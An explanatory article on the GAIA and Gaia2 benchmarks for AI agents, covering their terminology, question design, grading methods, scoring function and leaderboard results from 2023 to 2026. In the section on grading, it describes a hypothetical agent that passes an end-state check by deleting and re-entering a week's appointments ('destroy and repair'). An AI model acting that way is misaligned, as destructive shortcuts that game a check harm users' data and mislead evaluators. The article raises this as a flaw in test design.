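# The GAIA benchmark for AI assistants and open platforms for testing agents

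## What it means to test an AI agent

GAIA is a benchmark that researchers use to compare AI assistants. It is a fixed set of 466 questions, each with one correct answer. A team from Meta, the AI company Hugging Face and the open-source project AutoGPT published it in November 2023. The questions are conceptually simple, and a person with a browser and some patience can usually answer them. A language model can rarely answer them from memory, so it has to look things up, open files, run calculations and combine the results. In September 2025 Meta released a successor, Gaia2, and the platform it runs on, Agents Research Environments (ARE). ARE simulates a smartphone whose messages and appointments keep changing while the AI system works.

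A system's result on either benchmark is usually a single percentage. A language model cannot open a website by itself, so other software has to do it. More software marks the answer, and the website has to be available. Any of these parts, including the model, can raise or lower the score, which makes the percentage hard to interpret.

### One question, two kinds of test

One of GAIA's easiest questions is how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives the answer as 90. Suppose the user also wants to know how many patients would have been in each group if the trial had split them equally into three.

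To test a model on this, an examiner sends the question, the model writes a reply, and a grader compares the reply with 30. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this single exchange as the main way of evaluating earlier language models. If the model did not pick up the enrolment figure in training, it may well make one up.

An agent instead works in steps. The model first requests a web search. Software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests the page that looks right, finds the 90, requests a line of code that divides it by three, and writes its answer. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so an early mistake carries forward. If it opens the page of the wrong trial, its answer will be wrong even though it divides correctly. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a five-step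 task about 77% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time, if errors were independent and it never recovered from one. Real agents do sometimes recover. Mialon and colleagues saw GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, rephrase a search when the first results were poor.

"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" reports that GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which human annotators had needed the web, mostly because it had memorised pieces of the answer. So a question written to test browsing may not test it in every system.

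### The parts of an agent test

An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing an action, seeing its result and choosing again until it finishes. The system that looked up the trial is an agent, but the same model would not be one if it replied once from memory. A *tool call* is one request that the model writes for other software to carry out, such as searching for the trial or running the line of code that divides 90 by 3.

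The *scaffold* carries it out. This is the software around a model that turns it into an agent: the prompts, the loop, the tools, the memory of earlier steps, and any division into roles such as planner and browser. Small choices in the scaffold can decide a result. For example, if a scaffold passes the model only the opening lines of the NIH page instead of the whole page, the model may never receive the enrolment figure.

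The simplest common scaffold is the *ReAct loop*, in which the model alternates between writing a step of reasoning and making one tool call. For the trial, the model might write that the NIH registry should list the study, then request a search. After reading the results, it might write that the second one matches the dates, then request that page. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with three actions on Wikipedia: fetch the first five sentences of an article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, and submit an answer.

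The ReAct experiment is an early example of how the method around a model affects an agent's score. It tested several methods with the same model, Google's PaLM-540B, on questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The model scored 25.7% with actions but no written reasoning, and 27.4% with the ReAct loop. Reasoning alone, without access to Wikipedia, did slightly better at 29.4%. The best method scored 35.1%, more than nine points above actions alone. It ran the ReAct loop and, if that produced no answer within the step limit, took a majority vote among 21 answers the model had reasoned out from memory.

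Yao and colleagues then read through a sample of the ReAct loop's failures. In 47% the reasoning had gone wrong, often because the model kept repeating the same step. In 23% the search had returned nothing useful, though some of these failures were surely the model's fault, since it chose the search terms. In 29% the model's answer was right, but the grader marked it wrong because it did not match the stored answer exactly.

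A *harness* is the software that runs an evaluation. It loads the tasks, starts an agent on each, records what the agents do and applies the grader. A harness for GAIA might run the questions overnight and produce a table of right and wrong answers. Many developers also use the word for the scaffold. Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) because one researcher was puzzled that people at a machine-learning conference could not agree on what the two terms meant. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

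Official guidance is no further along. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for public comment. The draft describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and NIST invites suggestions on which terms the field should standardise. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, places agent evaluations outside its scope. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer system in which a test runs.

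The *environment* is the world an agent acts in during a test, including its state, its tools and the rules by which it changes. For the trial question, the environment is the live web. In Gaia2, it is the simulated phone, where the agent can take *read actions*, which only retrieve information (searching the inbox), and *write actions*, which change something (sending an email). The *verifier* is the program that determines whether a run counts as a success. A few lines of code can check whether a reply is 30, but a task that involves sending messages needs a more complex verifier.

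The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs because agents' results vary. An agent that solves 40, 42 and 44 tasks out of 100 in three runs has a pass@1 of 42%. This average doesn't show how consistently the agent performs. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight successfully 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time. Those figures apply to repeated attempts at a single task. An agent could also have a pass@1 of 70% across a whole benchmark because it always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, and more attempts would then make no difference.

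Finally, benchmark makers often split their questions into two sets. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 GAIA questions, now the *validation set*, and withheld the answers to the other 300, the *test set*. A developer can run an agent on the validation set, study its failures, adjust the scaffold and try again. For the test set, the developer submits answers to a public leaderboard and gets back a score. Repeated adjustment can fit a scaffold to the 166 validation questions in particular, so an agent's validation and test scores are not interchangeable.

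### What the benchmarks of 2023 measured

When GAIA appeared, one of the standard tests for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that was introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5% on it. The paper estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%, using top exam-takers' results where they were available and educated guesses where they weren't. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, which left little room to tell strong models apart.

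Harder exams have not stayed hard for long. By 2026, leading models scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a tougher version of MMLU, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate within months.

Mialon and colleagues had doubts about multiple-choice tests. A model can choose the right answer through bad reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether it has seen the answers before. They also had doubts about ever harder tasks, because people struggle to grade a book-length output, and a model used as the judge must be stronger than the one being tested. They proposed tasks that are laborious to complete but easy to check. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing, reading files and calculating) answered 15% of GAIA's questions correctly, compared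 with 92% for the human annotators. Because GPT-4 had come close to expert level on MMLU, this result suggested that exam scores were a poor guide to whether a system could complete a sequence of ordinary steps.

Tests of tool use already existed, but they mostly used closed sets of programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed commands through which one program uses another. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) included 73 working APIs and 314 dialogues, written by annotators, that contained 753 API calls. A model's call counted as correct if it made the same database query or change as the annotator's call and returned the same result. For APIs that fetched outside information, such as search engines, the team stored results recorded at one moment so that every model would receive the same text. *AgentBench* (2023) tested models in a wider range of environments, including an operating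 system's command line and real databases.

Mialon and colleagues objected that testing in a closed environment risks measuring how well an assistant has learned that environment's particular APIs. GAIA therefore prescribes no tools and tests agents on the real web, though I don't think this is purely a gain.

Li and colleagues froze their search results so that anyone could repeat the test under the same conditions. Pages on the open web change, and in 2023 the tools changed too. Plugins appeared in and disappeared from OpenAI's store during the GAIA experiments, and Mialon and colleagues warned that their score for GPT-4 with plugins was not easily reproducible.

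Two years later Meta returned to a closed environment, with two of GAIA's authors on the team. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced the platform, explains that this was partly because the web keeps changing, which makes results hard to reproduce, especially for tasks in which the agent changes something. The platform addresses the narrowness of earlier closed tests with a larger, more dynamic simulation.

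### Three ways to grade an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment from Thursday to Friday and confirm the new time.

A verifier can check only the final answer, as GAIA's does. This shows whether the answer is correct, but not how the agent reached it or what it changed. That is reasonable for the clinical trial task, because several routes lead to the answer of 90 and none of them changes anything. It works poorly for the dentist task, because an agent could pass by replying "Friday at ten" without changing the calendar.

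Checking the end state of the environment closes that gap. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. An end-state check shows whether the right change is in place when the agent stops, but not what the agent did along the way. An agent could delete the whole week's appointments, re-enter them one by one with the dentist on Friday, and still pass. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) call this "destroy and repair" and consider end-state checks insufficient because of it.

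Gaia2's verifier instead compares each of the agent's write actions with the *oracle actions*, the write actions that human annotators recorded as part of the correct solution. This check covers every change the agent made, including mistakes it later corrected, but it rejects valid solutions that the annotators did not record. If the annotators sent a message through one chat app and the agent uses another, the agent fails, so the tasks must leave little room for interpretation. The verifier does not grade read actions, because there are many legitimate ways to look something up. *ARE* treats GAIA's method as a special case of this one, where the only write action that counts is the message that delivers the final answer.

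Whichever method they choose, test designers have to decide in advance what counts as success, and a capable agent may find a solution they missed. Anthropic reports that a benchmark scored its model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking problem after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

### From GAIA to Gaia2

- **November 2023:** Mialon and colleagues published GAIA.
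- **September 2025:** Meta released ARE and Gaia2. The announcement, Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), explained that GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy for current models and that developers were close to solving the hardest.
- **April 2026:** Froger and colleagues presented the Gaia2 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

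## How GAIA's questions were made and what answering one takes

Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA's questions to be simple for people but laborious to answer, easy to interpret, hard to memorise and easy to use.

A person can see at once how to answer a simple but laborious question, but needs several minutes of searching, reading and calculating to do it. GAIA uses such questions because Mialon and colleagues argue that AI systems lacked the average person's robustness on them, and that artificial general intelligence depends on matching it.

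GAIA is easy to interpret in the sense that anyone can read the record of an agent's steps and see where it went wrong. For the clinical trial question, a reader only has to check that the agent opened the right study and copied the right number. The benchmark's small size also helps because a person can get to know 466 questions but not the nearly 15,000 in MMLU.

To make the answers hard to memorise, Mialon and colleagues required that none appear in plain text on the internet. They typed the questions into a search engine to check whether the first page of results gave away the answer, which it did for 7.4% of the easiest questions and none of the others. Some questions come close to breaking this rule. The answer to one is the city that holds a set of Vietnamese specimens from a 2010 catalogue of moths, and the catalogue's title contains the city's name. GPT-4 with web browsing found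 it in a single search. The rule also covers only the final answers, and GPT-4 had memorised some of the facts that lead to them.

GAIA's format makes it easy to use. Each question is a single prompt, sometimes with a file attached, and the answer is a number, a few words or a short list that a program can compare with the stored answer. The model gets no worked examples. On many other benchmarks, the number and wording of the prompts affect the result. Mialon and colleagues wanted to limit that influence, and their format does, but developers can still build any scaffold they like.

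### The comparison with proof of work

Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to proof of work, a technique from computer security in which one computer solves a laborious problem and another checks the solution almost instantly. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed an early version in the 1990s as a defence against junk mail. Requiring a small computation for every message would barely delay an ordinary sender, but someone sending millions would need a lot of computing time. Similarly, an agent that answers a GAIA question correctly has presumably done the searching and calculating that lead to the answer, and the examiner can check the answer without repeating that work.

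I think the word "presumably" matters here, because a right answer on GAIA is good evidence of work only as long as agents can't find or remember the answers. A proof-of-work puzzle is new each time, and its designers choose it because nobody knows a shortcut. GAIA's questions stay the same for years, and a person had to solve each one first to give the grader an answer to compare with. An agent that has come across the stored answer can skip the work, and one that remembers half of the facts can skip half of it.

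### Levels and capabilities

The questions fall into three levels, according to how many steps and how many different tools the annotator used:

- Level 1 (146 questions): no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions): roughly five to ten steps, with a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions): any number of steps and any number of tools.

The clinical trial question is at Level 1. In a Level 2 example, the user attaches a photo of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The agent has to read the label in the photo, find the standard and calculate the difference, which is +4.6 percent. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page, where developers download the questions, describes Level 1 as within reach of very good language models and success at Level 3 as a sign of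 a strong jump in capabilities.

More than half of the questions are at Level 2, so Level 2 affects the overall score most. Level 3 makes up only 16% of the benchmark, so an agent could fail every Level 3 question and still score 84%.

Mialon and colleagues call these definitions loose. The annotator who wrote the clinical trial question recorded eight steps, more than the definition of Level 1 allows. A question with fewer than ten steps can also be Level 3 if it involves complicated web navigation. Steps have no fixed unit either, so one person might count each click as a step while another counts a whole search as one.

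The levels describe how much work it takes a person to answer a question. The annotators who checked the questions took about 7 minutes on average at Level 1, 10 to 11 at Level 2 and nearly 18 at Level 3. The time rose with the number of steps, but less clearly with the number of tools. The models that Mialon and colleagues tested in 2023 showed a broadly similar pattern, doing worse at the higher levels.

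Puzzles are an exception. In one, someone has taken a Rubik's cube apart and removed a piece with two coloured faces, and the solver has to identify it from clues about the pieces already found. The clues rule out every two-coloured piece with blue, orange or red, and also the green and yellow one, so the missing piece is green and white. GPT-4 worked out that the red pieces opposite the orange ones had been found, but still answered red and yellow. Mialon and colleagues note that GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with puzzles, which are often Level 1 questions because they need no tools.

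The annotators also listed the tools they had used, and Mialon and colleagues grouped these into capabilities:

| Capability | Questions | Examples of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 355 | search engine, YouTube, Google Street View |
| Coding | 154 | Python, calculator, word-reversal script |
| Multi-modality (images, audio and video) | 138 | speech-to-text, image recognition |
| Reading varied file types | 129 | PDF viewer, Excel, PowerPoint |
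| None beyond a plain language model | 32 | spell checker, German translator |

A question can count towards several capabilities. Using Google Street View, for example, involves both web browsing and multi-modality. The "coding" label includes any question that needed a calculator, so a good result on those 154 questions doesn't show that an agent can write software.

Most of the about 110 attached files are ordinary office material, including 29 Excel spreadsheets, 18 PNG images, 15 PDFs and 13 text files. *OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question that comes with a ZIP archive containing a job advertisement and a spreadsheet of 50 applicants. The task is to count the applicants who lack exactly one of the required qualifications.

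These counts describe what the human annotators did. An agent may answer a question differently, for instance by remembering a fact that the annotator looked up. But annotators browsed the web for about three quarters of the questions, so an agent with a poor browsing tool is likely to score poorly however good its model is.

### From a photograph to "White; 5876"

One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one appearing much smaller than the other. The smaller one belonged to a NASA astronaut group, the name for each intake of new astronauts. The user wants to know which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and how many minutes he spent there. An agent could find the answer in six steps.

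1. Find the picture. The agent needs a web browser or a search engine, because the question gives only the date. The page for that day has the title "Apollo 12: Self-Portrait". A likely error is to open the picture for a different day, such as the current one.

2. Identify the smaller astronaut. The agent can look at the image, or it can read the caption, which NASA's *Index* of educational astronaut pictures reprints. Pete Conrad took the photograph on the Moon in November 1969 while Alan Bean was collecting soil, and Conrad's reflection appears in Bean's helmet. The smaller astronaut is therefore Conrad. The likely error is to choose Bean, who is the main subject of the picture.

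3. Find Conrad's group. A browser turns up NASA Astronaut Group 2, nine men whom the agency selected in 1962. An agent that lists them from memory may leave someone out.

4. Remove anyone who never flew. The browser is again the tool, this time for the nine biographies. Elliot See died in an air crash in 1966 before his first spaceflight, which leaves eight men. An agent that overlooks the instruction will answer with See and zero minutes.

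5. Compare the eight men's total time in space. Ed White has the lowest total. He flew once, on Gemini 4 in June 1965, for 4 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 12 seconds. Here an agent can easily compare single flights instead of totals. Neil Armstrong's first flight, Gemini 8, lasted less than 11 hours, but he later flew to the Moon on Apollo 11. White's biography also gives a time of 36 minutes, which is the length of his spacewalk.

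6. Convert the time and write the answer. With a calculator or a line of code, the agent gets 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes, and the 12 seconds disappear in rounding. The user wants the last name and the number with a semicolon between them, so the answer is "White; 5876". Apart from a slip in the arithmetic, the main risk is the format.

The first version of the question, which Mialon and colleagues published in November 2023, carried that risk. It asked for commas as thousands separators, but the stored answer was "5876". An agent that followed this instruction would have written "5,876". The conference version of the paper drops the instruction.

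The annotator answered the clinical trial question much more directly. They searched Google for "nih", opened the institute's website and searched it for "h pylori acne". They then narrowed the results to clinical trials and opened the one that looked right. After checking that its dates were January to May 2018, they switched to the tabular view and wrote down the actual enrolment, which was 90. This took eight steps and eight minutes, using only a browser.

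In the clinical trial question, an agent that opens the wrong trial can see that the dates don't match and go back. The astronaut question has no such check. An agent that chooses Bean in the second step will find a different group, the fourteen men selected in 1963. Four of them died before they could fly. Of the other ten, Bill Anders spent the least time in space, about six days on Apollo 8. The agent would then convert this to minutes and give a plausible but wrong answer.

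Hu and colleagues describe a real error that went unnoticed in this way. In another Level 3 question, the user is at the National Air and Space Museum east of the Potomac River, takes the metro in the wrong direction and asks how many stations they are from their intended destination. The annotator recorded about twenty steps, starting with working out which of two museums with that name was the right one. Hu and colleagues' scaffold, which divides the work between a planner and several workers, identified both stations and the line that connects them. But the planner had told a worker to count the stations *between* the two, and the worker correctly counted seven. The right answer is eight, because the destination counts as well.

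That answer scores zero, the same as if the agent had never found the museum. Mialon and colleagues defend this strictness on the grounds that a small difference in accuracy can make a large practical difference. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of its tasks still needs a person to supervise it, while one that makes none can work alone. That is a fair reason to mark seven as wrong, but it means a GAIA score can't distinguish an agent that can't do a task at all from one that goes wrong in a single sentence of its own instructions.

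### Writing and checking the questions

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions, then gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, who wrote more. The instructions required most questions to rest on a "source of truth", which could be a website likely to last, such as Wikipedia, or a file that came with the question. Puzzles needed no outside source.

Annotators were instructed to write questions whose answers were unambiguous, would not change over time, and consisted of a number or at most a few words. An AI assistant had to be useful for the question, and a person had to be able to answer it in a reasonable time. For Levels 2 and 3, annotators were advised to combine several sources. They were later also told to check each website's robots.txt file, where owners state which pages automated programs should avoid, because an agent could otherwise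 fail a question simply for respecting the owner's wishes.

The annotator who wrote a question also answered it and recorded the steps, the tools and the time it took. Hugging Face publishes these records for the validation set but keeps them private for the test set. A developer whose agent fails a validation question can therefore see how a person solved it.

Two other annotators then answered each question independently. If all three answers agreed, the question was ready. If they disagreed, either an annotator had made a mistake or the question was faulty and had to be repaired or removed. Mialon and colleagues describe this search for ambiguity as most of the work, because question writers rarely notice when their own question can be read two ways. A common fault was referring to a web page without giving a version or date, which explains phrases such as "as of August 2023" in the astronaut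 question.

The annotators drafted 623 questions, and two checkers answered each one. Both checkers agreed with the original answer for 55% of the drafts, only one agreed for 27%, and neither did for 18%. Mialon and colleagues counted 68% of the drafts as valid. These were the 55%, plus the drafts where one checker agreed and the other had made a mistake.

The share of valid drafts was 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. A likely reason is that each extra step gives two careful people another chance to read the question differently or rely on different sources. Human error may also have contributed, since the checkers got more of the valid questions wrong at Level 3 too. Level 3 questions best distinguish strong agents but are also the hardest to write, which may be why GAIA has only 75 of them.

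About 424 of the 623 draft questions were valid as they stood, and the finished benchmark has 466 questions. It can therefore include only about 40 repaired ones, unless the team also threw out valid questions for other reasons. These figures seem to conflict with Mialon and colleagues' statement that most of the disputed questions needed only a simple fix.

Each question took about two hours of annotators' time, including checks and repairs. At that rate, the whole benchmark took more than 900 hours. Mialon and colleagues argue that this one-time effort is probably small compared with the effort that goes into many untrustworthy evaluations. They also suggest that if models memorise the answers, other people can use the same instructions to write new questions. This would be slow, since 100 new Level 3 questions would require more than 200 drafts at the original pass rate, not counting repairs.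 The team doubts that software could write the questions without making them less varied and interesting, though it might be good enough for training data, where some ambiguity does less harm.

The annotators, including those who checked the questions, were all based in the United States, and the paper's breakdown of their education lists only university degrees, from bachelor's to PhD. "Simple for people" therefore means simple for US university graduates, who are not a cross-section of the public. The human score of 92% comes from the same group.

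In July 2026, a developer who publishes as anivenu (2026) audited the 165 questions of the validation set for *GAIA-Verified* and judged 27 of them (16.4%) defective. The audit removed 18 and corrected the stored answers to the other nine. Most of the faults came from changed web pages and the wording of questions, and few came from plain annotator error. In two cases the stored answer includes an article ("a" or "the"), although GAIA's standard prompt tells the model to leave articles out, so an agent that follows the prompt can't pass those questions.

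This pattern makes sense because three people who answer independently are unlikely to make the same slip, so the checks caught most outright mistakes. They are much more likely to share an everyday reading of a badly worded sentence and not notice that its literal meaning is different. anivenu counts a question as defective if a literal reading gives a different answer from the stored one. Mialon and colleagues had argued in advance that a question may be ambiguous for "a perfectly logical computer" but clear to people, and that this isn't a problem because AI systems should follow human preferences. That standard is reasonable for an assistant but less convincing for a benchmark that gives no credit for nearly correct answers, since an agent can lose a point by reading the question literally.

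### What GAIA leaves out

GAIA may require an agent to browse websites, but never to change anything on them, such as by uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting. Mialon and colleagues worried that if every developer tested these actions on live websites, the sites would fill up with fake comments and bookings. They left such tests to future work and pointed readers to closed environments like AgentBench. GAIA therefore doesn't test whether an agent would make mistakes like sending a message to the wrong person.

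All the questions are in English, and many depend on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues call this a big limitation. They point out that about 80% of the world's people don't speak English and about half of the web is in other languages, so a good score doesn't show how useful an assistant is to those people or on those pages. They don't give a principled reason for the choice and hope that others will fill the gap. The checks probably make that harder, because every new language needs its own writers and at least two checkers per question.

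GAIA also leaves out underspecified requests, which are common in real use. Few users would think to add that an astronaut with no time in space doesn't count, or to ask for a semicolon before the number of minutes. Without such details, a useful assistant would choose the most trustworthy source or explain where its answer came from. Mialon and colleagues accept that the details can make their questions sound unnatural. They kept them because each question needs exactly one right answer, and because a program can't easily judge whether an assistant has chosen a good source. GAIA therefore doesn't test whether an agent can work out what a vague request means, or whether it asks for clarification when it should.

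GAIA doesn't grade how an agent reaches its answer. An agent that guesses White because he died young gets the same point as one that compares all eight astronauts. Mialon and colleagues saw no simple way to grade every possible route, so they put ease of use first. They suggest that people or other models could grade the routes in future. These judges would rarely need expert knowledge, and they would be given the right answer.

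Because GAIA doesn't grade the route to an answer, the score also can't show which part of a system failed. An agent may miss the astronaut question because its image tool didn't recognise the reflection, even if the model's reasoning was sound. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that GAIA is meant to evaluate whole systems, and that the division between a language model and its tools may not last because future models may do more of the tools' work. This has largely happened with images, which leading models can now process directly. But a model still needs other software to open a web page, and most of GAIA's questions require using the web.

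## GAIA's scoring rule and its scores from 2023 to 2026

A program marks the answers to GAIA questions, so an agent can research a question perfectly and still get no point because of how it writes the answer. Scores therefore depend partly on which differences between the agent's answer and the correct one the program ignores.

### How the grader compares answers

Mialon and colleagues call their scoring rule *quasi-exact match*. The agent's answer must equal the stored answer after the scoring program removes small formatting differences. To limit these differences, a standard prompt requires the model to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas, dollar signs or per cent signs, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise.

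Hugging Face publishes the scoring function, a short Python program that uses one of three comparisons, depending on the form of the stored answer.

1. If the stored answer is a number, the function deletes dollar signs, per cent signs and commas from the agent's answer and tries to read the rest as a number. The two values must be exactly equal. If any words remain, the function can't read the answer as a number, and the agent fails.

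2. If the stored answer contains a comma or a semicolon, the function treats it as a list and cuts both answers at every comma and semicolon. The two lists must have the same length, and each element must match the one in the same position. For text elements, the function ignores spaces and capitals but not other punctuation.

3. Any other stored answer counts as text. The function removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from both answers, and what is left must be identical. A comment in the code explains that ignoring spaces lets "sea gull" match "seagull".

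In one question, the user attaches a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, not including drinks. GPT-4 answered "$89706.00". The stored answer is 89706.00, so the function deleted the dollar sign and found the two numbers equal. The same code gives these verdicts on other possible answers:

| Stored answer | Agent's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
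| 89706.00 | 89,706 | right | the comma disappears |
| 89706.00 | 89706 dollars | wrong | a word remains |
| +4.6 | 4.6 | right | the values are equal |
| orange, white | White, Orange | wrong | the order differs |
| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | wrong | the letters differ |
| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | wrong | the extra comma makes a third element |

The last row shows the first version of the astronaut question, whose instructions called for the comma in "5,876". The function splits the agent's answer into "White", "5" and "876" and rejects it without comparing any elements, because the stored answer has only two. If the question had asked only for the minutes, the function would have deleted the comma and accepted the answer.

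The function can also accept wrong answers. It strips punctuation from text, so "1.5 m" would match a stored answer of "15 m". Few stored answers should have that form, since the prompt discourages units.

Mialon and colleagues found that models of GPT-4's level easily followed the format, so a strong system probably loses only a few questions because of it, though in 2026 the leading systems are only a few questions apart.

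The rule's main advantage is that anyone can reapply it and get the same result. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) applied the official scoring function to 803 stored runs of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. The results matched all 218 scores that the company had recorded earlier.

### The human score of 92%

The human score is 93.9% at Level 1, 91.8% at Level 2 and 87.3% at Level 3. Mialon and colleagues calculated these scores from the two checkers' answers, counting only the draft questions that turned out to be valid.

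A draft counted as valid only if at least one checker agreed with its author. A sound question that both checkers got wrong therefore couldn't lower the human score, and the score couldn't fall below 50%. The published shares allow a rough reconstruction of the score. Both checkers were right on 55% of all drafts, and only one was right on another 13%. For every 100 drafts, that makes 123 right answers out of 136 on the valid ones, or about 90%. Rounding explains only part of the gap to 92%.

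Across all the draft questions, the checkers agreed with the question writers 68.5% of the time. That figure understates human accuracy, because many of the disagreements came from faulty questions. The true rate lies between 68.5% and the published 92%, and is probably close to 92%. If the two checkers' mistakes were independent, both would miss a sound question less than 1% of the time, and the published 92% would correspond to a true rate of about 91%. At Level 3, 87% would become 85%. But people tend to miss the same hard questions, so the selection probably inflates the published scores by more than this.

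The people also had the advantage of answering in 2023, when the web pages behind the questions were fresh. Their answers don't seem to have gone through the scoring function, since the form they filled in records a checker's own statement that "my answer matches the correct answer", so a checker who wrote "St. Petersburg" would probably have passed.

For these reasons, a system that scores 92% under the official rules probably answers more questions correctly than a single annotator would have under the same rules. However, each annotator worked alone and answered once. If three of them had voted on every question, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. That would be a better comparison for systems that let several models vote.

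### The scores of 2023

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First page of search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.7% |

The last column gives the average score across levels, weighted by the number of questions in each. For GPT-4 with plugins, this is (146 × 30.3 + 245 × 9.7 + 75 × 0) / 466 = 14.6, which Mialon and colleagues round to 15%.

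ChatGPT's users had to choose either a mode that could run code and read files or a set of at most three plugins. For the 15% result, Mialon and colleagues made this choice for each question, guessing which abilities it would need. They therefore call the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do if it selected its own tools well.

They may also have tested this version on only some of the questions, because they had to type each one into ChatGPT by hand. No whole number of right answers out of 146 gives 30.3%, and none out of 245 gives 9.7%. AutoGPT's scores do fit the full benchmark, with 21 right answers out of 146 and 1 out of 245.

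AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold, let GPT-4 choose its tools automatically. It did slightly better than GPT-4 alone at Level 1 and worse at Level 2, where it answered one question correctly. It was also slower than the human annotators, averaging 7.6 minutes at Level 1 and 11.7 at Level 2. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the weak results came from how AutoGPT called the model, including its prompts and settings. In 2023, GPT-4's score more than tripled when a person chose its tools, but barely changed with AutoGPT.

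### From 15% to 93%

| Date | System | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 14.6% | all levels |
| January 2024 | FRIDAY | 34.5% | validation |
| March 2024 | Microsoft's multi-agent experiment | 39.4% | validation |
| September 2024 | Trase | 35.55% | test |
| October 2024 | Trase Agent v0.2 | 47.3% | validation |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Deep Research | 67.4% | validation |
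| Early 2025 | Manus | about 73% | validation |
| By mid-April 2026 | OPS-Agentic-Search and openJiuwen-deepagent | 92.36% | test |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab | 93.36% | test |

GAIA scores first jumped without a new model. In results that Hugging Face published for the validation set, GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 9.7% in mid-November 2023. Two agents using the same model then scored much higher: FRIDAY reached 34.5% ten weeks later, and Microsoft's system reached 39.4% in March 2024. Tools and scaffolds must account for much of this rise, though only controlled comparisons can separate their effects. Level 3 remained hard, and Trase Agent v0.2, the leader in October 2024, solved only 7 of its 26 questions.

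Scores on the test set were lower at the time. *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, a page from Trase investor Red Cell Partners, reports that Trase first led the test set in September 2024, with 35.55%. A month earlier, Trase's agent had scored 40.0% on the validation set.

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent for long web searches that runs on its o3 model. According to Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, it scored 67.36% with one attempt per question and 72.57% when OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most common one. Red Cell Partners points out that OpenAI used the validation set, and reports that Trase later reached 66.78% on the test set. Manus, a system of several agents with browser, code and file tools, followed Deep Research within weeks.

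By mid-April 2026, Steel.dev listed two systems at 92.36% on the test set, or 278 of 301 questions. They were Alibaba Cloud's OPS-Agentic-Search and openJiuwen-deepagent, which came from Suzhou AI Lab and the company Shuqian Tech. Both had narrowly passed the human score, about two and a half years after GAIA appeared. (The test set now contains 301 questions and the validation set 165, not the 300 and 166 that Mialon and colleagues first announced.)

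The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, is from CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. The entry scored 93.36%, or 281 of 301 questions, and no higher official test score is known as of early December 2026. In the blog post *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company puts the cost at about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 for running models. It trained no model of its own and used Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images, and OpenAI models where they helped. Its scaffold checks every action and has fallbacks for when a source fails, including seven ways to fetch a web page.

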